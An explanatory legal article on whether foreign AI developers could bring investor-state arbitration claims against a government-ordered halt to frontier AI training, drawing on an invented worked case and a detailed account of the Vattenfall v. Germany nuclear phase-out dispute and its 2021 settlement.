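# Investor-state arbitration claims against government-ordered technology halts

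## How investor-state arbitration works and what a technology halt is

Investor-state arbitration, also called investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS), allows a foreign investor to sue a government before arbitrators under a treaty. The government being sued is the host state, where the investment is located, and the investor's country of nationality is the home state. The largest share of these disputes have involved mines, oil and gas fields, and power stations. Some of the best-known disputes began when a government restricted a product for the public good. Vattenfall sued Germany over its exit from nuclear power, and Philip Morris sued Uruguay over its rules for cigarette packets.

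A government that orders an AI developer to stop work could face the same kind of claim. In the worked case, which is invented, a US developer owns a $10 billion centre in a country called State H through a holding company in Singapore. The centre is for training frontier AI models, the most capable ones. An international body declares that AI has reached a level of ability that governments had agreed in advance to treat as dangerous. State H then orders an 18-month halt to frontier training, and the developer wants compensation. No published award on a halt to AI training is known, so any view of how a tribunal would decide the worked case is inferred from other industries.

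### Why states agree to arbitrate

An investor cannot move a data centre or a mine once it is built, and so worries that the host government will change the terms after the money has been spent and that local courts will side with the government. Under investment treaties, states address this worry by promising foreign investors fair treatment and a neutral forum for disputes. In return, the host state hopes to attract capital, technology and expertise, and its own companies gain the same protection abroad. Governments now compete for AI infrastructure in particular. Data centres made up more than a fifth of global greenfield investment in 2025, according to a United Nations report cited in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar, 2026).

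The promises vary from treaty to treaty, but the main ones recur:

- The host state may not expropriate without compensation. This covers the taking of title and also indirect expropriation, a measure that leaves the investor its title but takes away substantially all the value or use of the investment.
- Fair and equitable treatment (FET) forbids arbitrary, unfair or procedurally defective treatment and, on many readings, the defeat of legitimate expectations, which an investor reasonably formed from the state's commitments or conduct and relied on when investing.
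- National treatment forbids treating a foreign investor worse than a comparable domestic one.
- Most-favoured-nation treatment forbids treating the investor worse than a comparable investor from a third country.
- Full protection and security obliges the state to protect the investment, above all from physical harm.
- An umbrella clause, common in older treaties, turns the breach of a specific undertaking to the investor into a breach of the treaty.

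Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, expect FET to be central when technology companies sue.

An investor can take a state to arbitration only if the state has consented. Joining ICSID, the World Bank Group's centre for these disputes, does not count as consent, according to the preamble to ICSID's *Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes*. States usually consent in an investment treaty, by making a standing offer to arbitrate with any qualifying investor from the other country. The offer extends to investors the state does not know about and to measures it has not yet considered. The investor accepts in writing, normally by filing the claim, and after that neither side can withdraw its consent unilaterally. A government can leave the ICSID Convention on six months' notice, but any consent it gave before the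 notice was received remains valid.

Some states have also made the offer in their domestic law. About 17 per cent of the 132 national investment laws in force contain explicit or implied advance consent to arbitration, according to *Investor–State arbitration under investment laws* (2025), a study by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. A developer with no usable treaty might still be able to go to arbitration under such a law.

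### From the notice of dispute to the award

Treaties commonly require the investor to begin with a notice of dispute and then wait, often six months, to allow for negotiation. If the talks fail, the investor usually chooses among several sets of arbitration rules. UNCTAD reports that about 60 per cent of treaty cases have used ICSID's rules and 32 per cent those of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law.

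In an ICSID case the request goes to the Centre's Secretary-General, who registers it unless the dispute is manifestly outside the Centre's jurisdiction. Registration takes three weeks on average, according to ICSID's *Overview of an Arbitration*. Each side then normally appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides agree on a president. If the tribunal is still incomplete after 90 days, either side can ask the President of the World Bank, who chairs ICSID's governing council, to appoint the missing arbitrators.

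The tribunal rules on its own jurisdiction, as a preliminary question or together with the merits. It decides by majority after written pleadings and a hearing, and must give reasons. A state gains little by refusing to take part, because the tribunal can proceed without it. The process may take years, according to a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. In the worked case, State H's 18-month halt could well be over before the tribunal ruled.

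An ICSID award cannot be appealed. Within 120 days, either side may ask a new three-member committee to annul it on any of five grounds: a defect in how the tribunal was formed, a manifest excess of its powers, corruption of an arbitrator, a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure, or a failure to state reasons. A mistake of law is not one of these grounds, and State H could not get an award annulled just because it thought the arbitrators had misjudged the danger of a new AI model. If an award is annulled, either side can submit the dispute to a new tribunal.

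### Enforcement, and what an award can do

ICSID has 158 member states, and each must enforce the financial part of an ICSID award as if it were a final judgment of its own courts. The developer could therefore pursue State H's assets in any of them. Collecting the money is harder than winning the award, because the Convention does not change each country's law on immunity from execution, which generally protects embassies and other property in public use from creditors. If State H refused to pay, the investor's home state, which must otherwise stay out of the dispute, could take up the claim itself.

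Winners in non-ICSID cases rely on the New York Convention of 1958, under which national courts recognise foreign arbitral awards. Those courts can refuse on limited grounds, including public policy, and the courts at the legal seat of the arbitration can set the award aside. A government that lost over a safety measure would therefore have somewhat more room to resist than under ICSID. Norton Rose Fulbright reports, on anecdotal evidence, that voluntary payment is not unusual, in which case the winner does not need to go to court.

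Tribunals normally award money rather than strike down laws. The ICSID Convention fits that practice, since courts in other member states only have to enforce an award's "pecuniary obligations". State H could therefore lose the case, pay the award, and keep its halt order in force.

An ICSID tribunal may recommend provisional measures while a case is pending, and tribunals have often treated such recommendations as binding. A developer could ask the tribunal to recommend suspending the halt, but would probably struggle to succeed, since arbitrators usually look for harm that money could not repair and the government would argue that the halt protects public safety.

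### How often investors sue and win

At the end of 2025, there were 2,661 investment treaties in force and 1,463 known treaty cases, 56 of them new that year, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026). The true number of cases is higher because some arbitrations stay confidential. ICSID's register, which also includes conciliations and claims under contracts, listed 1,118 cases on 30 June 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026).

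States have won 38 per cent of the concluded treaty cases. Investors have won money in 29 per cent, and in another 3 per cent the tribunal found a breach but awarded nothing. The parties settled 17 per cent, mostly on confidential terms, so the state may have paid or softened the measure in some of those. The remaining 13 per cent lapsed.

These shares probably overstate how well states do on the merits. In its study of 99 cases that invoked domestic investment laws, UNCTAD found that states won about 40 per cent of all concluded cases, but investors won 58 per cent of decisions on the merits. The figures differ because tribunals dismissed many claims at the jurisdictional stage. States win a similar share of treaty cases overall, which suggests, but does not prove, the same pattern. If it holds, the outcome of the worked case would depend heavily on whether the developer, or its Singapore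 company, is entitled to sue.

The sums involved have grown. Between 2015 and 2024, investors claimed an average of $981.8 million, and those who succeeded received an average of $230 million before interest, according to UNCTAD's *Energy supply and extractives* (2025). A claim for the full $10 billion in the worked case would be about ten times the average claim. Even a state that wins has to pay for its defense, which costs roughly $5.7 million on average in legal and tribunal fees.

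Of the investment treaties in force, 85 per cent date from 2010 or earlier, and only about 4 per cent of all known cases have relied on newer ones. UNCTAD found that three quarters of the treaties signed since 2021 contain an exception for good-faith measures in the public interest. But a government that ordered a halt tomorrow would more likely face a claim under a treaty from the 1990s. Treaties from that period were written without AI in mind and often lack such an exception.

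### What counts as a halt order

A halt order is a binding government measure that stops a company from using or developing a technology, temporarily or permanently. It might be a statute, a ministerial decree or the withdrawal of a licence. Eftekhar lists licence revocations, blocked platforms and data centre closures among the measures that could lead AI investors to sue.

How long a halt lasts affects how much the investor loses. Germany closed its nuclear plants permanently, whereas State H's order runs for 18 months, after which the developer still has a building, a power connection and the prospect of starting again. That makes it harder to argue that the state has taken substantially everything. But chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a temporary order may become permanent in effect if the government keeps renewing it.

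Whom the order covers also matters. A general halt applies to every developer above some threshold, while an individual halt names a company. A company singled out will ask why its rivals are still running and whether anyone heard its side first. The distinction can be slight in practice, because if State H has only one frontier training centre, even a law written in general terms shuts down only one firm's plant.

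The source of the decision also affects the government's defence. A government that acted on its own assessment has to defend its own evidence, while one that acted on an international finding can point to experts it did not appoint and to other countries taking the same step. This makes a charge of protectionism less plausible, but a government relying on an international finding may have looked less closely at the particular site it closed.

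### From a capability trigger to a national order

In the worked case, State H issues its order under a halt agreement, an international agreement that commits states to order halts to frontier AI training when agreed conditions are met. No such agreement exists yet. Its main mechanism would be a capability trigger, a defined AI ability that obliges the parties to order a halt once a system is officially found to have it. The ability might be carrying out a complete AI research programme without human help.

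The first step would be a test, and the agreement would have to settle who runs it, on which models, and what result counts. Once a designated body declared that a model had met the definition, the parties would be obliged to one another to impose a halt. The developer would not yet have any obligation, since treaties do not usually bind companies directly. State H would still have to turn its promise into domestic law, perhaps through a statute passed in advance, a condition in the centre's operating licence or an emergency decree. The operator would have to stop training only when a regulator served it with the resulting order.

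An investor would attack this last step. It could not use ICSID to sue the body that made the finding, because ICSID hears disputes between a member state and a national of another member state. But an organ of State H issued the order, and under the customary law of state responsibility, the acts of a state's organs are acts of the state.

State H would reply that it had no choice. The strength of that defense depends partly on how the agreement requiring the halt was drafted. If the agreement fixed the scope and length of every halt, State H would be responsible for little beyond having signed it. If it left those matters to each government, State H would be responsible for choosing 18 months over six, or a full shutdown over a cap on computing power. Even with no discretion, State H would still be bound by its earlier promises to foreign investors, because a duty under one treaty does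 not by itself cancel a duty under another.

### Orders and pauses in 2026

The United States came close to a halt order in June 2026. On 12 June its Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for all users (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

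This measure was temporary, purely national and aimed at one firm, and it applied to the use of finished models rather than training. Anthropic is an American company, so it could not have brought a treaty claim against its own government. If a foreign-owned developer had been in its place, the tribunal would have had the difficult task of separating the loss caused by the ban on foreign users from the loss caused by the company's decision to switch the models off for everyone.

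A government can also pressure a company without issuing an order. In July 2026 the US administration was deciding which companies could use new frontier models and had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Such a request is not a halt order, but an investor who complied might try to prove that it had no real choice.

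A developer that chooses to pause has no investor-state claim, because there is no state measure to challenge. Anthropic's pause of November 2026, for example, was voluntary. A supplier or shareholder who lost money through such a pause would have to rely on contract or company law.

Treaty claims over AI are so far only predicted. In March 2026, Eftekhar called them "a very likely, if not an already existing, scenario" but named no case. Lightfoot and colleagues found relatively few treaty claims in the wider technology sector. Most did not concern new regulation, although some arose from bans or exclusions on national security grounds.

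## The Vattenfall claim over Germany's nuclear phase-out

In May 2012 the Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought an ICSID claim against Germany over a law that shut its nuclear plants early. The arbitration lasted nine and a half years and ended in a settlement under which Germany paid Vattenfall €1.425 billion. The arbitrators never ruled on whether Germany had breached its treaty obligations, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the same law and decided which losses required compensation.

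### From the 2002 deal to the closing dates of 2011

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power years before the Fukushima accident. The government and the power companies agreed on a phase-out in 2001, and parliament wrote the agreement into law in 2002. The law gave each plant a quota of electricity it could still produce before closing, with no fixed closing date, and let owners transfer unused quota to newer plants. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the quotas reflected a working life of 32 years per plant, which would let the owners recover their investment and earn an adequate profit. The government also guaranteed undisturbed operation in the meantime, subject to conditions.

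In 2010 a new government decided to keep nuclear power for longer as a bridge to other energy sources. A law in force from 14 December 2010 gave the plants enough extra quota to run for another 12 years on average. Parliament also introduced a tax on nuclear fuel, which raised about €6.3 billion between 2011 and 2016, according to the Federal Constitutional Court (2017). The court struck down the tax in 2017, and the operators got their money back.

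The extension lasted less than eight months. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactor cores at Fukushima in Japan. Within days the German government announced a three-month moratorium that stopped the country's oldest reactors. The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act took effect on 6 August 2011. It cancelled the extension and gave every plant a fixed closing date for the first time, with the last plants due to shut by the end of 2022. Vattenfall's plants at Brunsbüttel and Krümmel were among those that lost the right to produce electricity on the day the law took effect.

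Until 2011, an owner whose plant stood idle could use its quota later. Once each plant had a fixed closing date, any quota left at that date was worthless unless the owner could transfer it. An AI halt could likewise cause either a permanent loss or a delay. If State H had licensed the training centre for a fixed term that kept running during the halt, the developer would lose those 18 months for good. If State H extended the licence by the length of the halt, the developer would mainly suffer delay, though its chips would still age.

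### The three-month shutdown in the German courts

The moratorium is the part of the German case that most resembles an emergency halt order. The federal environment ministry asked the states to order the shutdowns under a provision of the Atomic Energy Act that allows a temporary stop when a plant breaks the rules or may be dangerous. The state authority in Hesse ordered a three-month shutdown of the energy company RWE's two Biblis reactors without hearing the company first.

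RWE challenged the orders, and in February 2013 the Higher Administrative Court in Kassel declared them unlawful. German law normally requires an authority to hear a company before issuing an order against it, and the court found no good reason for skipping that step. It also held that the authority had not shown that the conditions for a temporary stop were met and had not exercised its discretion properly. In December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal.

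E.ON, another large operator, did not challenge the shutdown orders in court when they were issued. It later sued for about €380 million in damages, but the regional court in Hanover dismissed the claim in July 2016 because E.ON had not contested the orders. Vattenfall had less to lose from the moratorium because both of its plants were already offline after technical faults.

The Kassel ruling suggests a simple precaution for State H, which is to hear the developer before ordering the halt. If the danger looked immediate, State H could order a stop of a few days and hold the hearing during it. An investment tribunal would not have to follow German administrative law, but a developer would probably present the failure to hear it as a procedural defect under fair and equitable treatment.

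### The claim under the Energy Charter Treaty

Vattenfall sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral treaty that protects foreign investment in the energy sector. An AI developer would normally need a different treaty, because a training centre uses electricity but does not produce or supply it.

The claimants were the Swedish parent company, Vattenfall AB, and four German companies in its group. They also held shares in a third plant, Brokdorf, according to ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021). They argued that Germany had unlawfully expropriated their investments, broken obligations it had entered into with them, and denied them fair and equitable treatment. They also accused it of unreasonable and discriminatory conduct, and of failing to provide the constant protection and security required by the treaty.

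Early reports put the possible damages at more than €700 million, according to IISD's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out Put to the Test in International Investment Arbitration*. The claim grew to €4.7 billion, the figure recorded in UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*. Vattenfall later reduced the claim six times as it received money from sources such as the sale of unused quota and salvaged parts.

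Germany tried to shorten the case and failed. In January 2013 it asked the tribunal to dismiss two claims about the nuclear fuel tax under an ICSID rule for claims that are "manifestly without legal merit". The tribunal refused, saying it needed fuller argument from both sides. In 2014 Germany asked it to decide jurisdiction before anything else. The tribunal refused, and the two sides argued jurisdiction, liability and damages together at a two-week hearing in Washington in October 2016. A government that hopes for early dismissal of a claim over an AI halt could likewise have to pay for a full defence before it knows whether the tribunal has jurisdiction.

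The Energy Charter Treaty allows a local company under foreign control to bring an ICSID case. According to Shiralkar's *Vattenfall Dispute Settled*, Germany argued that this let the German subsidiaries take part but gave them no treaty protection of their own, so they could recover only in proportion to the Swedish parent's shareholding. This objection could have cut an award sharply, because Vattenfall owned only half of the company that ran Krümmel. In 2018 the tribunal asked both sides about its jurisdiction over three of the subsidiaries, but it never decided the question.

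### The Achmea objection

In March 2018 a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union gave Germany a new argument. The Dutch insurer Achmea had sued Slovakia under an investment treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia, and the court ruled that the treaty's arbitration clause was incompatible with EU law. Arbitrators under such a clause might have to interpret EU law, but they are outside the EU's judicial system and cannot refer questions to the court.

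Germany argued that the Vattenfall tribunal lacked jurisdiction under the Achmea judgment because Sweden and Germany are both EU members. The European Commission also made submissions. On 31 August 2018 the tribunal accepted that Germany had raised the objection in time, but refused to dismiss the claims. It read the Energy Charter Treaty as allowing investors from any state in the treaty to sue any other, and found no clause that exempted disputes within the EU.

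In November 2018 Germany asked ICSID to remove all three arbitrators, soon after they had questioned the parties about jurisdiction and damages. ICSID rejected the request in March 2019. Shiralkar recounts that in a second attempt, Germany argued that the tribunal had shown an appearance of bias by planning to hold the damages hearing online over Germany's objections. That attempt also failed, and the hearing went ahead by video in November 2020.

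The EU court eventually took Germany's side on the Energy Charter Treaty. On 2 September 2021, in a case between the energy trader Komstroy and Moldova, it said that the Achmea reasoning also ruled out arbitration under that treaty between an EU investor and an EU state. By then Germany and Vattenfall had signed their settlement. EU states have also agreed to end most of the investment treaties among themselves. In the worked case, the Achmea reasoning would help State H only if both State H and the investor's home state belonged to the EU, and Singapore does not.

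### What the Constitutional Court upheld

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall had meanwhile challenged the Thirteenth Amendment before the Federal Constitutional Court. Companies owned by the German state cannot normally invoke constitutional rights. The court made an exception to let Vattenfall, which belonged to the Swedish state, invoke them, partly because the company would otherwise have had no legal protection against a German statute.

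On 6 December 2016 the court upheld most of the law. It ruled that parliament could fix closing dates and cancel the 2010 extension without compensation. The cancelled quota was more than 1,804 terawatt-hours (TWh), nearly twice what the plants had left of their 2002 quota. The court assumed that a plant produces about 10 TWh a year. But the operators had done nothing to earn the extension, which parliament had granted for reasons of energy policy. The moratorium also came only three months after the extension took effect, too soon for the operators to have reorganised their businesses around it.

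The Federal Constitutional Court also found no expropriation. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), it explained that expropriation under the German constitution requires the state or a third party to acquire the property, and nobody had acquired the plants or the quotas. Indirect expropriation under an investment treaty does not normally require such a transfer, so Vattenfall could lose this argument in the German court and still make it in the Washington arbitration. German law could also require compensation without expropriation if a restriction on the use of property would otherwise be disproportionate.

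The operators called the law irrational because parliament had accepted the risks of nuclear power in late 2010 and rejected them a few months later, although nobody had learned anything new about the safety of German reactors. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in Germany, but held that parliament could still react to it. The court reasoned that the decision to permit a high-risk technology is political and depends heavily on public acceptance, especially when an accident is very unlikely but could do enormous damage. It added that public fear alone will often not justify a sudden policy change that devalues protected investments, and that any serious interference with rights needs weighty public reasons.

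Fukushima could therefore justify an act of parliament even though it had not justified the shutdown order in Hesse. Parliament had wide freedom to decide whether Germany should use nuclear power, while the authority in Hesse could act only within the conditions parliament had set. On that reasoning, a statute that names a capability trigger as a ground for a halt would protect State H better than a regulator's attempt to interpret a general safety power broadly.

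### The two losses that called for compensation

The first loss was of quotas allocated in 2002. Because of the fixed closing dates, Vattenfall could no longer use about 46 TWh of its quota in its own plants, roughly 30 per cent of what it had received in 2002 and about two thirds of what it still had at the end of 2010. RWE stood to lose between 36 and 42 TWh, or about a fifth of its remaining quota. E.ON and EnBW, the fourth large operator, could use all of their remaining quotas and still have spare capacity.

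The court gave these quotas much stronger protection than it gave the 2010 extension. Parliament had granted them in 2002 to make up for ending the operators' unlimited right to run the plants, and had meant the operators to rely on them. A changed political view of a known risk was not enough to justify cutting such a transitional arrangement short; keeping it would have to threaten serious harm to important public interests. The two companies' lost quotas equalled about eight and a half years of output from a single plant, compared with about 262 years for the whole industry's original quotas. Letting the companies use the lost quotas would have done little to delay the phase-out.

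The judges also considered whether Vattenfall could limit its loss. It could sell quota to E.ON or EnBW, but they were the only possible buyers and both had limited capacity, so they could largely dictate the price. The court did not hold Krümmel's long idle periods against Vattenfall, because before August 2011 the operators had no deadline for using their quotas and so no reason to hurry.

Germany's case was weakest on Krümmel, which the law closed after a little over 27 years, the only plant to fall well short of the standard 32. Germany pointed to no specific safety problem that would have prevented a restart, and the court found that different closing dates for individual plants would have avoided the shortfall without delaying the end of the phase-out. If State H halted one developer for longer than others, it would need to be able to explain why.

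The second loss concerned money that operators had spent because of the 2010 extension. Parliament did not have to compensate them for losing the extension itself, but it did have to make some provision for investments they had made in reliance on it and that lost value when it was cancelled. This covered only investments made between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. A promise in a coalition agreement or a bill still before parliament was not enough to rely on. E.ON and RWE gave the court examples of such investments.

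A similar cut-off could matter in an AI case. Suppose State H passed a law inviting developers to build, and an international body later announced that it was testing whether a model had reached the capability trigger. Under the German court's reasoning, money spent between those two dates would be easier to recover than money spent after the announcement. A treaty tribunal might choose different dates, but it would probably also consider what the developer could reasonably have expected when it spent the money.

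### Why the first repair law failed

The court did not set an amount of compensation. It kept the Thirteenth Amendment in force and gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct it by paying compensation, letting certain plants run longer or finding some other solution. Some observers thought the companies had lost. Clean Energy Wire (2016) quoted one reaction: "The companies' billion-euro demands are done for."

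Parliament chose compensation and passed the Sixteenth Amendment in July 2018. Vattenfall challenged it, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in the company's favour in an order of 29 September 2020. According to the court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the law had never come into force. Parliament had provided that it would take effect only once the European Commission approved the payments as state aid or gave a binding statement that they needed no approval. Germany had obtained only an informal, non-binding letter from the Commission's competition department.

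The law would have failed even if it had taken effect. It required operators to try to sell their unused quota on adequate terms before claiming compensation but did not define "adequate", so an operator had to accept a poor price or risk receiving nothing. The law also limited compensation to two thirds of the quota for Brunsbüttel and half for Krümmel, because the plants had shared ownership. Vattenfall feared that its payment would be reduced twice, once by this limit and again because it only partly owned the operating companies. The court found the wording too unclear to rule that out.

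Almost four years after the first judgment, Germany still had no valid compensation rules. A government that wants to pay developers for an AI halt could avoid some of this trouble by putting a formula and a start date in the halt law.

### The 2021 settlement

On 5 March 2021 the government announced an agreement with all four operators. RWE (2021) welcomed it as a comprehensive solution after ten years. The parties signed a contract on 25 March, and it took effect later that year with a new amendment to the Atomic Energy Act. The payments, in millions of euros, were as follows.

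| Company | Unusable quotas | Devalued investments | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 |
| RWE | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| PreussenElektra (E.ON) | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285 | 142.5 | 2,427.5 |

These amounts come from the German environment ministry's summary of the talks, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. The Federal Government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power* gives the same total, rounded to €2.428 billion. IISD's *European Energy Disputes Update* mistakenly gives €2.8 billion.

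Germany paid Vattenfall and RWE €33.22 for each megawatt-hour (MWh) they could no longer produce, which for Vattenfall was about 35.3 million MWh. E.ON bought a further 13 million MWh of Vattenfall's quota for €13.92 per MWh, and Germany made up the difference of €19.30 per MWh. Vattenfall received €1.606 billion in all, including €181 million from E.ON.

Germany paid RWE for quotas related to Mülheim-Kärlich, a plant that had shut permanently in 2001. RWE had received that quota for dropping a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrawing a licence application. The payment was therefore partly for an earlier settlement that Germany's new law had undermined.

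In return, the companies agreed to end their legal proceedings over the phase-out. The Vattenfall tribunal suspended the arbitration in March 2021. On 1 November Vattenfall asked it to discontinue the case, Germany agreed, and the tribunal issued its final order on 9 November. Each side paid its own legal costs and half of the tribunal's. The tribunal did not decide whether owners should receive compensation when a democratic decision closed their plants before the end of their economic life. It wrote in the final order that this was the question in the case, which had never been about whether Germany should have nuclear power.

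### Whether Germany paid too much

Boué (2021), an arbitration lawyer, argued in *Vattenfall vs. Germany* that Germany paid "much too much". He compared the government to someone who pays a ransom after the kidnappers have lost their hostage. Two days before the settlement became public, an adviser to the EU court had concluded that EU law barred claims like Vattenfall's. On this view, Vattenfall might have won an award that it could not enforce, and Germany could have let the case continue at little risk.

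The EU court's ruling six months later supported Boué's reading of EU law. But Germany would still have had obligations even if the award had been worthless, because the Constitutional Court had twice ordered it to provide a remedy. Boué's argument omits those rulings. The award might also have had value, since Vattenfall could have tried to enforce it against German assets in ICSID member states outside the EU.

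Critics have a better argument about the price. E.ON paid €13.92 per MWh for the same kind of quota that Germany valued at €33.22, which might suggest that taxpayers paid more than twice the market rate. But this market had hardly any buyers. The court had already said that Vattenfall did not have to accept whatever its competitors offered, and compensation at E.ON's price would have left Vattenfall worse off than the companies that could use their quotas themselves. The contract says the higher figure was derived from current market conditions, but its preamble does not show the calculation, so the objection remains open.

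German politicians were divided as well. Clean Energy Wire reported that a Green member of parliament called Vattenfall's claims "impertinent" after the 2020 ruling, and that the environment minister, Svenja Schulze, defended the settlement as significantly cheaper than the companies' original demands. That is true of Vattenfall, which received about 30 per cent of the €4.7 billion it had claimed, although the size of a claim is weak evidence of its worth.

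Vattenfall described the payment as the end of discrimination. It had complained that its competitors could use their production rights and it could not. Its chief executive, Anna Borg, called the sum "a conservative implementation of the court decisions" in *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* (2021). The Constitutional Court had found unequal treatment without good reason, but this was not discrimination against foreigners, since RWE, a German company, suffered in much the same way and E.ON owned the other half of Krümmel. Vattenfall would have had trouble using the finding to argue that Germany favoured its own companies, though a tribunal might still have called the treatment arbitrary.

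### What the treaty claim added

The settlement is weak evidence that investment treaties make technology halts expensive. RWE, EnBW and PreussenElektra together received just over €1 billion without bringing treaty claims. Germany paid RWE and Vattenfall the same rate for lost quota, although only Vattenfall had an arbitration under way. According to the preamble to the contract (Deutscher Bundestag, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs*, 2021), the payments were meant to meet the Constitutional Court's requirements.

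The arbitration may still have influenced the deal. Germany insisted that the deal end the arbitration, which suggests it saw some value in that, and the prospect of an award could have encouraged it to offer all the companies more money. No public document separates this effect from that of the court rulings.

A developer in the worked case could not count on the same result. Vattenfall had access to a constitutional court willing to review an act of parliament, and its quota gave a definite measure of its loss. If State H's courts offered no comparable protection, the developer would have only its treaty claim, and the Vattenfall arbitration ended before the tribunal decided what such a claim was worth.

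## Which AI companies and shareholders could bring a claim

Vattenfall could sue because it was Swedish, Sweden and Germany had both joined the Energy Charter Treaty, and its power stations were in Germany. Before a tribunal considered whether a halt order was fair, an AI developer would also have to show that a treaty is in force between its home state and the host state, that it has the right nationality, that the treaty protects its investment, and that the investment is linked to the host state's territory. Some of the largest AI companies would often fail at this stage because the United States has no investment treaty with many of the countries where they build.

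### A usable treaty and the right nationality

Some treaties, such as the US-Australia free trade agreement, protect investors but give them no general right to arbitrate. Many of China's early treaties allow arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. Tribunals disagree about whether that wording also lets them decide if an expropriation took place.

A company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated. Some treaties also require the company to have a real seat there. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Zeph Investments v. Australia* (2026) mentions a claimant against the Czech Republic that failed because it could not prove it had one. Where incorporation is enough, a company incorporated in Singapore can be Singaporean even if its owners, managers and money all come from California.

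Shareholders can also sue, since treaties normally list shares among the assets they protect. In *CMS v. Argentina*, a tribunal let a US company claim over its stake of just under 30 per cent in an Argentine gas transporter, and tribunals have generally accepted claims by minority shareholders since then. According to Lightfoot and colleagues, US investors in the online retailer Coupang have threatened a claim against South Korea. Individuals can also be investors, but the ICSID Convention excludes anyone who holds the host state's nationality, including a founder who is also a citizen of another country.

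### Which AI assets count as an investment

Most treaties define investments broadly. Germany's model treaty of 2008 covers "every kind of asset". The 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda also requires the asset to have the characteristics of an investment, such as committed capital, an expectation of profit or the assumption of risk. A few treaties, including the one between Canada and Peru, protect only the assets on a closed list.

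ICSID tribunals often apply a further test, the Salini criteria, named after *Salini v. Morocco*, a 2001 decision about a motorway contract. Under these criteria, an investment involves a contribution of money or other assets, some risk, a certain duration, and a contribution to the host state's economy. Tribunals outside ICSID tend to apply only the first three.

Duration could be a problem for a young AI project. The Salini tribunal referred to a minimum of two to five years, and a training centre might run for only a few months before a halt. The developer would reply that it had intended to operate for much longer and had already spent years on planning and construction. A tribunal would probably accept this argument, since otherwise a government could avoid a claim by ordering a halt early.

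Data centres are the assets that most easily fit these definitions. Their developers have paid for land, construction and a grid connection, and bear the risk that demand for AI will fall. Lightfoot and colleagues think most treaties would protect the data centres that large technology companies build or lease abroad.

Chips are movable property and would normally qualify as an investment, along with the building that houses them. But many developers rent computing power from a cloud provider, in which case the chips are the provider's investment and the developer has only a contract. A ten-year contract for a whole building might count as an investment, while a pay-as-you-go account looks more like an ordinary purchase of services. A single halt could produce two claims over the same machines, from companies with different home states.

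Model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training, are harder to classify. They may be the developer's most valuable asset, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects them. The developer could describe them as trade secrets or know-how, and a treaty that covers all intangible property would help its claim. The developer would also have to show what the halt took away. It could copy finished weights to another country and use them there, unless the order also forbids their export. An unfinished training run is more vulnerable to a halt, though the developer could save its progress and continue elsewhere if it had enough chips.

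Training data raises similar difficulties. According to Lightfoot and colleagues, no published award has decided whether data is a protected investment. They suggest it might qualify as a database right, know-how, or a contractual right, or under a general reference to intangible property. However, many legal systems do not treat data as property. In a pending case, *Einarsson v. Canada*, shareholders of a geophysical company complain that Canada disclosed seismic data the company had created or acquired. A ruling for them would help a developer that had paid to produce its own data more than one that had copied text from the public web.

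The developer may not have to win each of these arguments separately. Tribunals have often treated a whole project as one investment even when some of its parts would not have qualified alone. If the centre qualified, the weights and data used there might be protected as part of the same project.

This analysis has three authors, two of whom work for Cooley, a law firm. Law firms serve clients who may bring such claims, so the authors' expectation that tribunals will adapt to digital assets warrants some caution. They acknowledge that it "remains untested in arbitral practice".

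### Whether the investment is in the host state

Treaties usually protect only investments in the host state's territory. In *Bayview v. Mexico*, water users in Texas sued under NAFTA, the former North American trade agreement, claiming that Mexico had withheld river water they were entitled to. The tribunal held that NAFTA did not protect investors whose investments were wholly within their own country. In *Apotex v. United States*, a Canadian drug maker had made its drugs in Canada and done the work needed to meet US rules there. The tribunal regarded its US sales as cross-border trade, not as an investment in the United States.

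A developer that served users in State H from servers in its own country would be in much the same position as Apotex. If State H banned its model, the developer would lose customers but might have no investment there to sue over. Other tribunals have been more generous. In *SGS v. Philippines*, a liaison office with a few employees was enough of a link, although the claimant did most of its work abroad. In *Société Générale v. Dominican Republic*, loans paid out from France counted because the borrowers and the economic effects were in the Dominican Republic. Eftekhar argues that a company may have made an investment if it needs a local licence or has to install servers to offer its model.

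This problem is more likely to arise when a government halts the use of a model than when it halts training. Frontier training requires a large data center, which is normally in the country that orders the halt.

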